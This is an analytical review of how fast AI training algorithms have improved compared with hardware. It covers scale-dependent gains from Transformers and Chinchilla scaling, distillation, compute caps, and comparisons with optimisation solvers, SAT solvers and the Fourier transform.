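| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57 |

By this measure, improvements to the model alone were slower than Moore's law. Multiplying the two separate gains gives 44, but changing both at once gave only about 15, so the gains seem to overlap. That fits poorly with Patel and Han's view that the gains are mostly independent. They base that view on test scores, where simply adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation.

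The experiment is too small to show how the split looks in a leading model. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Several changes to the recipe, such as those that keep long runs stable, help only at larger scale. Patel and Han think such work was valuable mainly because it made large runs possible, and measuring the compute saved at a fixed score doesn't capture that.

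The choice of test also matters. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes patents, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older Reddit-linked pages, probably because the benchmarks ask general questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the texts differently.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reaches a similar split by rough guesswork. It starts from nanochat, a small project that matched GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the estimated cost. It attributes a factor of 6 of that reduction to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to code that suits the hardware. The factor of 5 for learning algorithms, spread over seven years, is 1.26-fold a year, close to Patel and Han's figure for model recipes. The post estimates that all improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, apart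 from the Transformer itself and its main settings, probably total less than 10-fold.

Separating improvements in data from improvements in algorithms is unnecessary for forecasting what a training budget will buy, but it matters more for a comparison with chips. Most of the text collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering one archive more carefully can yield only limited gains.

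### Distillation and benchmark tuning

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, its teacher. Researchers usually count only the small model's training compute. By that count, DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, looks more than thirty times as efficient as its teacher, the language model BERT, because it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT could not be trained without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute.

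Whether to count the teacher model's compute depends on the question. Scher leaves it out because someone who wants to catch up can use models that already exist. But distillation doesn't let a laboratory surpass the best existing model with the same compute, so gains from it are weak evidence of progress at the frontier.

Distillation alone does not seem to explain the high estimates. The main estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, about 6-fold a year, excludes models known to be distilled. Including them lowered the estimate slightly, to about 5-fold a year. However, companies rarely disclose distillation, so the main sample may still contain some distilled models.

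Benchmark tuning raises scores without a matching rise in general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report publicly with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could easily be chance. With k at 0.168, that difference would correspond to a factor of 2 in compute. If companies had built up that advantage over two years, removing it would lower the 6-fold yearly rate to about 4-fold. The test would miss any tuning that raised scores on both groups of benchmarks.

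### What the estimates leave out

Some omissions make progress look slower than it is. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use post-training to teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The newer benchmark studies capture some of the gains from post-training, but companies publish too little about the compute it uses for anyone to estimate a trend. Ho's survey lists estimated gains of 5- to 30-fold from individual post-training techniques, and of roughly 10-fold from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests.

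Reasoning models also shift some of the computation from training to use, because they write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a roughly 40-fold gain in training efficiency per year. But the newer model cost more to run on the benchmarks, because its price per token was similar and it used many more tokens. Measuring only training compute leaves out this extra cost.

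Scher considers this a minor problem because a single task usually costs little. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could misuse a model, which is Scher's concern, but less so for a comparison with hardware, which depends on the total cost of the computation.

Research priorities may also make compute look more necessary than it is. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* observes that few people try to make algorithms work well with little compute, and that methods for large models often do worse than older ones when researchers scale them down.

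### From FLOP to training time

All these training estimates count FLOP, so the objection about running time applies to them too. It is much weaker for large dense Transformers than for image networks, because old and new Transformers use the same kind of arithmetic and hardware utilisation in large training runs has, if anything, risen.

A 3-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency compounds to 243-fold over five years. If hardware utilisation halved over the same period, training would still become about 122 times faster on the same hardware, or 2.6 times faster each year. Utilisation would have to fall roughly 43-fold, for example from 40% to less than 1%, to bring the gain down to the rate of Moore's law.

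Keeping utilisation steady while adding chips can take a lot of engineering that the utilisation figures don't show. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose utilisation drops from 60% to 40% when it adds chips, and whose engineers then bring it back to 60%. Calling this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain while also counting the new chips in full would credit the same speed twice. The post suggests that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may have done something similar when he estimated a gain of about 4-fold a year. Estimates based on operation counts avoid this mistake, because restoring utilisation doesn't change the number of operations.

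The objection has more force for mixture-of-experts models, which include several of the recent record holders. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. If it trained at half the utilisation of the dense Qwen2.5-72B, its tenfold saving in FLOP would be a fivefold saving in time, and the yearly rate would drop from about 40-fold to 13-fold. A single difference like this distorts the annual figure more when the interval between the two models is shorter.

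However, FLOP counts probably understate the improvement over older models. More than half of the models that Ho and colleagues analyzed were not Transformers, and most of those were recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which use GPUs inefficiently. The Transformer's advantage in training time was therefore probably larger than its 7.2-fold advantage in FLOP.

When a paper on image networks gave too little detail to count operations, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated FLOP by multiplying the training time by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation rate, often 30%. If a network actually ran at 10%, this would triple its apparent FLOP and make it look less efficient, so their estimate already includes part of the penalty for poor utilisation.

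Prices provide another way to estimate progress without counting operations, though they measure the cost of using a model, not of training it. Scher cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues that found the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts that figure but attributes most of it to distillation, in which small models learn from large ones that keep improving.

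## Are the gains the same at every scale and against every baseline?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, from a student's experiment to a company's biggest training run. This assumption is hard to test with records of finished models. The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues had too few starting models at different scales, and Ho and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that their extrapolation ignores the effect of scale.

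Whitfill recommended experiments instead, because researchers who train the models themselves can vary the method and the compute separately. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran such experiments on small language models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and concluded that most of the measured gain comes from two changes that save more compute as the training run grows. If they are right, a large company has gained far more from algorithms than a small laboratory has, and the yearly rate of progress depends on the old method chosen for comparison.

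### Replacing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped single parts for older ones. They measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern choice | Older choice | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67 |
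| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

No single change saves as much as a factor of two, and the savings overlap. Gundlach and colleagues reversed all of these changes except the optimiser, which left something close to the original 2017 Transformer. Multiplying the individual effects predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but the measured figure was 1.33. Compared with an LSTM, the predicted figure was 21.7 and the measured figure was 7.9. In both calculations, switching from the LSTM to the 2017 design increases efficiency about sixfold, so the overlap is among the later refinements.

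Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The size of the overlap is uncertain, though. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

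Even with generous allowances for other improvements, the total gain at this scale is far below the factor of 22,000 estimated statistically from finished models. Published estimates suggest factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76.

### Two lines with different slopes

Scale could explain the gap. Suppose a model's loss follows a power law in its training compute C:

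loss above the minimum = A × C^(−α)

The minimum is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line and α is its steepness. If two methods have the same α, their lines are parallel and the better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the better method has a larger α, the lines spread apart and the reduction grows with scale.

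To measure the slopes, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text. Their fits were:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Modern Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which an LSTM's compute must exceed a Transformer's. With C as the Transformer's compute, this is

gain = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

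The Transformer's gain grows with compute, C, raised to a power of about 0.39. The gain is about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 37 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a hundred times more compute makes the advantage six times as large, although neither method has changed. The published figures, from unrounded fits, are 7.9 at the loss a Transformer reaches with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29 at the loss it reaches with roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

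The later refinements, by contrast, had little effect on the scaling exponent. It was 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, and changing the optimiser barely affected it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the savings from these refinements as constant across scales.

### Bigger models or more text?

The second change that depends on scale is in how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla team recommended increasing model size and training text at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute someone would waste by following Kaplan's rule, assuming that Chinchilla's formula for loss is correct. They did not test this by experiment.

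For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their formulas give a Kaplan model about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens of text, and a Chinchilla model about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule could match the Kaplan model's loss with 3.7 times less compute. The two rules do equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the reduction in compute grows to about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP.

This calculation shows how much anyone who had been following the worse rule gained by switching to the better one. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rule many developers followed.

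### The extrapolated total

By the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use, training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. It reached 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023. Extending the fitted lines to that level gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain in 2023 | Share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
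| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, but both estimates come from a single extrapolation. The Transformers in the experiments were already trained on plenty of text for their size, so the fitted lines give the combined gain, about 1,300-fold, and the Chinchilla formula only divides it between the two changes.

A 3,360-fold gain since 2012 is about 2.1-fold a year. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times as large. Better data and tokenizers could account for most of the difference, but Gundlach and colleagues considered the published figures for them too uncertain to include.

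Summaries of the paper's first version give larger numbers. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the paper, put the two changes' share at 91% for a 2025 run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives that version's total as 21,400-fold. The current fits would give roughly 8,000- to 10,000-fold at the same compute, so the revision seems to have roughly halved the estimate.

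### Small laboratories may gain more from chips

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold for someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold hardware gain from Moore's law over ten years.

The comparison is too close to settle which was faster. The 20-fold estimate leaves out data and tokenizers, and including them at the published values would raise it to nearly 100-fold. The 32-fold estimate is based on an assumed doubling every two years, but peak speed per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which gives only 16-fold over ten years. LSTMs also leave much of a GPU idle, so the saving in training time was probably larger than the saving in FLOP. However, the paper covers eleven years, from 2012 to 2023, which is enough for Moore's law to reach 45-fold.

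Most of the small-scale gain came at once, with the Transformer in 2017. Over the next six years, the changes in the table above cut the compute needed at small scale by a factor of about 2.6, since the Chinchilla rule makes no difference there. Moore's law gives an eightfold gain over the same period. Unless better data made up the difference, a small laboratory that already used Transformers gained more from cheaper chips than from new algorithms.

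### Which old method is the baseline?

Dividing out the components of the 3,360 shows how much the starting point matters.

| Baseline | Gain by 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 3,360 |
| 2017 Transformer, Kaplan's rule | 9.6 |
| 2017 Transformer, Chinchilla's rule | 2.6 |
| Modern dense Transformer | 2 |

The gain over the 2017 Transformer with Kaplan's rule averages 1.46-fold a year for six years, almost the same as Moore's law. The total gain of 9.6-fold is close to the rough limit of tenfold in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, though that post draws partly on the work of Gundlach and colleagues.

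The choice of baseline can change the yearly rate of improvement even more than the total. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same algorithm and differ only in compute, which grows at the historical rate. Measured against LSTMs, the series improves 63% a year. This follows from the slopes, because 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute, raised to the power 0.39, is about 1.7. Every model in the series is also twice as efficient as a dense Transformer, so the yearly improvement against that baseline is 0%.

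The figure of zero assumes that the mixture-of-experts gain is constant. Forethought, a research organisation, cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, with estimates of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. If so, the series would also improve against a dense Transformer, but still without any new ideas.

This goes further than the LessWrong critic's objection that an inefficient baseline makes every later method look better. If AlexNet was two to four times less efficient than it needed to be, dividing the 44-fold gain by that factor once corrects for it, and growth after the first improvement stays the same. But an LSTM baseline adds to the growth rate every year as long as compute keeps rising.

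This problem affects Hernandez and Brown's 7.5 million-fold estimate for effective compute, which assumes that a saving measured on small networks also holds for the largest runs. It doesn't affect their 44-fold figure because they held the target at AlexNet's accuracy, so the compute needed to reach it shrank over time instead of growing.

An LSTM is still a fair baseline for measuring past progress, because a company with nothing better would have needed enormous amounts of compute to match later models. But it is a poor baseline for forecasting, because the companies whose progress is being forecast already use Transformers.

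Hardware gains depend less on scale and baseline. If one chip does twice as much of the same arithmetic per dollar as another, the ratio is the same whether a customer buys ten or ten thousand, and comparing both with a chip from 2012 doesn't change it. Hardware progress also accounts for part of the measured algorithmic gain. At an exponent of 0.39, chips that improve 1.4-fold a year would alone raise the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM by about 14% a year, because the same budget buys larger runs.

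### Can experiments this small support the claim?

The LSTM runs used at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends their fitted line by roughly five orders of magnitude. In an article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called the first version's extrapolation heroic. Even the 29-fold gain probably requires extrapolation. According to the fitted line, an LSTM needs close to 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach the corresponding loss, several times more than the largest LSTM in the experiments would have used.

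Extrapolating that far turns small errors in the slopes into large errors in the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain across that range, so the paper's explanation of the gain is more robust than its estimate of the total.

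The experimental setup may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. The largest LSTM has 20.5 million parameters, but 19.3 million of them are in the embedding table, which stores 384 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens. That leaves only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer that makes the network an LSTM. Training also propagated errors back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformer used sequences of 128. Both choices could affect the slope, and it is hard to predict from networks like these how a large LSTM would behave.

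Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one. But they found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. They admit that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Something similar happened with SGD, which researchers long thought was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a later study nearly closed the gap by choosing the right settings. The comparison may also understate the Transformer's advantage, because it used passages of only 128 tokens and the advantage is probably larger on long ones.

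The constant savings may be too low as well. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We run out of data in 2028-2031* points out that much the same refinements gave about a tenfold saving in the NanoGPT speedrun, which uses a 124-million-parameter model. The speedrun included far more tuning and the new optimiser Muon, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But some refinements may also save more at larger scale. Extrapolating the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 in the same way would nearly double the later refinements' value between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP.

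The experiments used one collection of text and did not examine better data. Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Filtering data may become less useful with scale, as one paper cited by Forethought finds. In that case, the data gains that researchers measure on small models would shrink at the frontier.

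Other evidence on the slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a speech study in which Transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs, and other studies in which the choice of design hardly changed the exponent. The Transformer's advantage seems likely to grow with compute, but the figure of 352 could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Gains that shrink and gains that grow

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed dividing advances into those that help at any scale and those that need a lot of compute. From published results, they estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture of experts by a factor of 7 to 11, and they classed both as compute-dependent. They estimated a factor of about 1.7 each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which they considered independent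 of compute.

The 50-fold gain for the Transformer comes from a comparison with an ensemble of several translation networks. Some of it probably reflects how much compute ensembles use, as with the 61-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown reported for translation.

Sanderson and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, each for 50,000 steps. They compared each change with a plain baseline, and a value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

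| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The combined gain from the three supposedly compute-independent changes, which should help equally at every scale, fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold when the model roughly doubled in size. The drop may only reflect the short runs, since the full-size model would need about 600,000 steps to finish training. At each size, the combined gain was close to the product of the three individual gains, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found strong overlap.

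The other two methods are only weak evidence for scale dependence. Multi-query attention saves memory by letting parts of the attention layer share data, but its main benefit is making a trained model run faster, which the experiment didn't measure. Sparse attention compares each word with only some of the earlier ones. In the larger model it reached a loss of 3.42, better than the baseline's 3.54, so by the paper's definition its gain must be at least 1, but the paper prints 0.96. If the losses are correct, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful as the model grew, which would be better evidence for scale dependence than the printed gain.

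### Do researchers need large runs to find good methods?

Researchers may be able to find an advance at small scale even if it helps mainly at large scale. Josephson (2025), a co-author of Sanderson's, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that researchers first developed the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention with around 10¹⁹ FLOP or less. That is about seven orders of magnitude less compute than the frontier training runs of 2025 used.

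On this view, the main question is whether small experiments can predict large gains. A method that improves faster with scale can lose in small runs, but several such runs at different sizes can still show that it will win later. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller. But predicting how a known recipe will scale is easier than comparing two new ones, and tiny errors in their estimated rates of improvement can reverse the predicted ranking at much larger scales.

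Josephson answers a similar objection by noting that a leading laboratory's "small" experiment may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than an outside researcher can afford. Researchers could use those runs to learn which methods will scale, without training a frontier model. This seems right, and it means a compute shortage would slow the search for algorithms but not necessarily stop it.

### What would happen if compute stopped growing?

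If the largest runs stopped growing, the part of measured progress that comes from using the same methods with more compute would stop at once. New methods could still reduce the compute required, but it is hard to estimate how fast from the historical rate, because that rate combines both sources of progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the extreme case with a simple formula:

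capability = min(A, T) × T

A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does not increase capability until T grows too.

The same paper offers another explanation of the evidence. Companies' budgets were growing rapidly, so researchers looked for methods that would use them well. They had little reason to look for methods that needed more compute than anyone had, and no way to test them. If compute had been scarce for a long time, they might have found methods that got more out of small runs, as some academic groups do now. If this is right, the historical record is full of scale-dependent methods because researchers were looking for them, and it doesn't show what else they could have found.

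DeepSeek-V3 offers some evidence that a shortage of compute can encourage efficiency. Its Chinese developers had limited access to the best chips, and they reported a final training run of 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. But DeepSeek-V3 relied partly on mixture of experts, which Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-dependent, and its training run was large by historical standards. It therefore doesn't show that progress would continue at the old rate if compute were frozen.

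This matters for the idea of a software-led acceleration, in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind their successors, and those successors make further improvements even faster, without additional chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates that for this loop to sustain itself, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, which is about 9% a point when spread over 16 points of progress. The loop therefore seems too weak to sustain itself at present, though it is getting stronger.

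The 15% threshold assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in compute. If scale dependence halved the effect of better algorithms at fixed compute, the threshold would double to about 31%. The compute needed for experiments is a separate constraint. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the sceptics' case that finding new ideas takes more and more experiments, so fixed compute would eventually slow even very capable AI researchers.

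In the Epoch AI article, Ho considers an acceleration less likely than before, partly because of scale dependence, but does not rule it out. AI researchers might find many methods that help at today's scale, or one that scales much more steeply than the Transformer. Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide, because if each level of compute makes new kinds of methods worthwhile, freezing compute at 10³² FLOP could leave far more to discover than freezing it at 10²⁷.

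The same uncertainty affects proposals to limit training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, partly on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap could after five years match a 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP run that used the original methods. Forethought concludes that if much of the threefold gain depended on growing compute, the cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. But a cap would give researchers a strong reason to look for methods that work below it.

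## Do algorithms improve as broadly as chips do?

The LessWrong commenter who criticized the 44-fold figure contrasted it with Moore's law, which improves a wide variety of software. Evidence from the rest of computing partly supports this contrast. Most algorithms have improved more slowly than chips, but a minority have improved far faster, and newer chips speed up some kinds of program much more than others.

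### Six domains and a warning about selection

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Where Grace could compare algorithms with hardware, algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much progress.

Where nobody had run old and new programs on the same machine, Grace estimated software's contribution by subtracting hardware's estimated share from the total progress. Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 Elo rating points a year over four decades. Based on estimates of how much a faster computer raises a program's rating, Grace attributed about half of this gain to hardware and the rest to software. The hardware estimates were very noisy, and any error in them changes the software share by the same amount in the opposite direction.

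Grace warns that these gains probably overstate typical progress, because people tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly. In one physics example, a report that argued for more spending on simulation credits algorithms with a ten-million-fold speed-up of one kind of simulation between 1970 and 1995, and hardware with a thousandfold speed-up. Grace puts more trust in competitions, whose organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. In competitions for logic solvers, performance rose only 5 to 15% a year, while surveys that picked their problems afterwards found faster progress.

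The same caution applies to the AlexNet series, because Hernandez and Brown chose a task on which researchers already agreed progress had been large.

### The 470,000-fold gain in optimisation

One of the fast-improving fields in Grace's survey is mixed-integer programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many factories to open. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes a test of twelve versions of a commercial solver, CPLEX, dating from 1991 to 2007. All ran on identical machines, using 1,892 real-world problems. Multiplying the average speed-ups between successive versions gave a total speed-up of more than 29,000-fold. A rival solver, Gurobi, started at about the speed of the last CPLEX version tested and became 16.2 times faster by 2012, for a combined gain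 of about 470,000-fold. Moore's law gave about 1,500-fold over the same 21 years.

These are running times on fixed hardware, so the objection that operation counts don't measure speed does not apply. However, Hernandez and Brown point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that Bixby was Gurobi's chief executive and had an incentive to show large gains. They also knew of no related field with a larger measured gain over that period. A single CPLEX release in 1998, in which the developers added ideas published over the previous thirty years, produced more than a tenfold speed-up.

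Bixby also multiplied together the gains from successive versions, though each comparison left out the problems that neither version could solve within about eight hours. The set of problems therefore changed from one comparison to the next, and the product may not describe the gain on any fixed set. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a direct comparison of the first and last CPLEX versions in which the gain was only 68-fold, compared with 256-fold from Moore's law over the same 16 years. But 68 is too low, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit, and nobody knows how long it would have needed for the rest.

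Koch and colleagues tested the best solvers from about 2001 and from 2020. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, better algorithms made mixed-integer programming about 50 times faster and linear programming, which has no whole-number requirement, about 9 times faster. New hardware made the old code about 20 times faster, so algorithms improved more than hardware for mixed-integer programming but less for the closely related linear programming.

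The 50-fold figure leaves out the 62% of problems in a standard collection that no old solver could finish in a day. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for those. Counting each failure as if the old solver had finished at the time limit gives a 37-fold speed-up with a one-hour limit and a 335-fold speed-up with a 24-hour limit. The result therefore depends on the time limit, much as the result for image networks depends on the accuracy target. The 50-fold figure may also include some hardware progress, since the new solvers could use all eight cores of the test machine and most of the old ones could use only one. One member of the team worked for a company that sells a solver.

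### Old solvers on new machines

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared algorithmic and hardware progress in SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They ran three solvers from 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 and a 2019 computer, with 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows, for each group of solvers on each computer, how many problems at least one of the three solved.

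| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| From 2003 | 53 | 134 |
| From 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

Old solvers on the new computer did slightly better as a group than new solvers on the old computer. Individually, they almost tied, with the old solvers solving 105, 96 and 71 problems and the new solvers solving 105, 100 and 72.

Twenty years of hardware progress barely increased the number of problems that even older methods could solve. A solver from 1998 solved 7 problems on the old computer and 9 on the new one, and a modern implementation of an early method solved 6 on both. The new computer ran these programs much faster, but for many hard problems the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps, a computer that is 20 times faster can only increase n by about 4 in the same time. Faster hardware lets almost any program finish the same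 job sooner, but it doesn't always let the program do much more.

Some of the algorithmic gain also depended on new hardware. The solver that won a 2019 competition solved 187 problems on the new machine but only 72 on the old one, where it fell well behind the other two modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect its developers tuned it for modern chips with large caches. They warn that the near-tie may not hold for other solvers or problems.

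### Why problem size decides the answer

In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had sped up computing far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the council's evidence came from linear programming alone. They collected 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem, from 57 textbooks and traced each family's history through more than 1,100 research papers.

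An algorithm counted as an improvement if its number of steps grew more slowly with the problem size, n. For example, replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n cuts the number of steps by a factor of n / log n, which is about 100 for a thousand items, 50,000 for a million and 33 million for a billion. Doubling a chip's speed gives the same speedup at every size. Whether the algorithm or the chip improved more therefore depends on n.

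| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family overtakes hardware only when problems reach about a trillion items. Nearly half the families improved little or not at all at any problem size. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone replaced an algorithm whose number of steps grew exponentially with problem size. Those gains are real, but they are measured against algorithms that nobody could have used on even moderately sized problems, which makes the baseline even weaker than AlexNet.

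Algorithms also improve in jumps and can reach a limit. One textbook problem is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first method, in 1977, took n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and by 1982 researchers had reduced this to n. Nobody can improve much on that, because a program has to read every number. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known by then, and the share fell in later decades.

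The survey provides little direct evidence about neural networks because it covers only methods that guarantee an exact answer. Sherry and Thompson suggest that algorithms have been especially important in machine learning because its data sets are so large, but this extends their finding to a field they mostly excluded. Gundlach and colleagues did find a similar pattern in their language-model experiments, where the Transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute.

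Like the comparison of 44 with 11, the survey counts steps for algorithms but uses timed benchmark results for hardware. It therefore misses improvements that only reduce memory use or split work across many processors. Sherry and Thompson checked whether newer methods hide large constant factors, such as taking 50n steps instead of n. They found almost no increase in these factors in the 65% of algorithm families where they could count the steps.

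### The Fourier transform

Operation counts and practical speed can diverge widely, as they do for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Computing it directly takes about n² operations for n samples, while the fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about n log n. MRI scanners and mobile phones rely on the fast version.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about linear circuits, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that about n√(log n) operations are enough for the Fourier transform in this model, apart from an arbitrarily small extra power of the logarithm, and that no circuit of this kind can do better. For a signal of 2³⁰ samples, about a billion, log n is 30. Ignoring constants, the saving is

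(n log n) / (n√(log n)) = √(log n) = √30 ≈ 5.5

The original FFT needed about 36 million times fewer operations than the direct method for the same signal. The new saving would double to 11-fold only for a signal of 2¹²⁰ samples, far more than any computer could store.

No practical speed-up is known. Maier reports that OpenAI's paper gives no implementation or explicit constants, so the new method could need more operations than the FFT at every realistic size. The model also doesn't count the time spent moving data, which is most of the running time in real FFT programs.

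An earlier OpenAI result, from October, reduced the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 10⁻¹³. Ignoring constants, that saves about a hundredth of one operation for 2³⁰ samples. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls it amazing but of "absolutely no practical value, for now".

Fitting the existing FFT to the chip has helped much more. Some networks for long sequences use the FFT to apply very long filters with fewer operations, but they run slower than their operation count suggests because the FFT makes poor use of a GPU. *FlashFFTConv* (Fu, Kumbong and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the calculation for the GPU's matrix units, making it up to 7.9 times faster than the standard PyTorch version and whole models up to 4.4 times faster. A study that tracked only the growth of the operation count would have missed this 2023 speedup but recorded a breakthrough in 2026.

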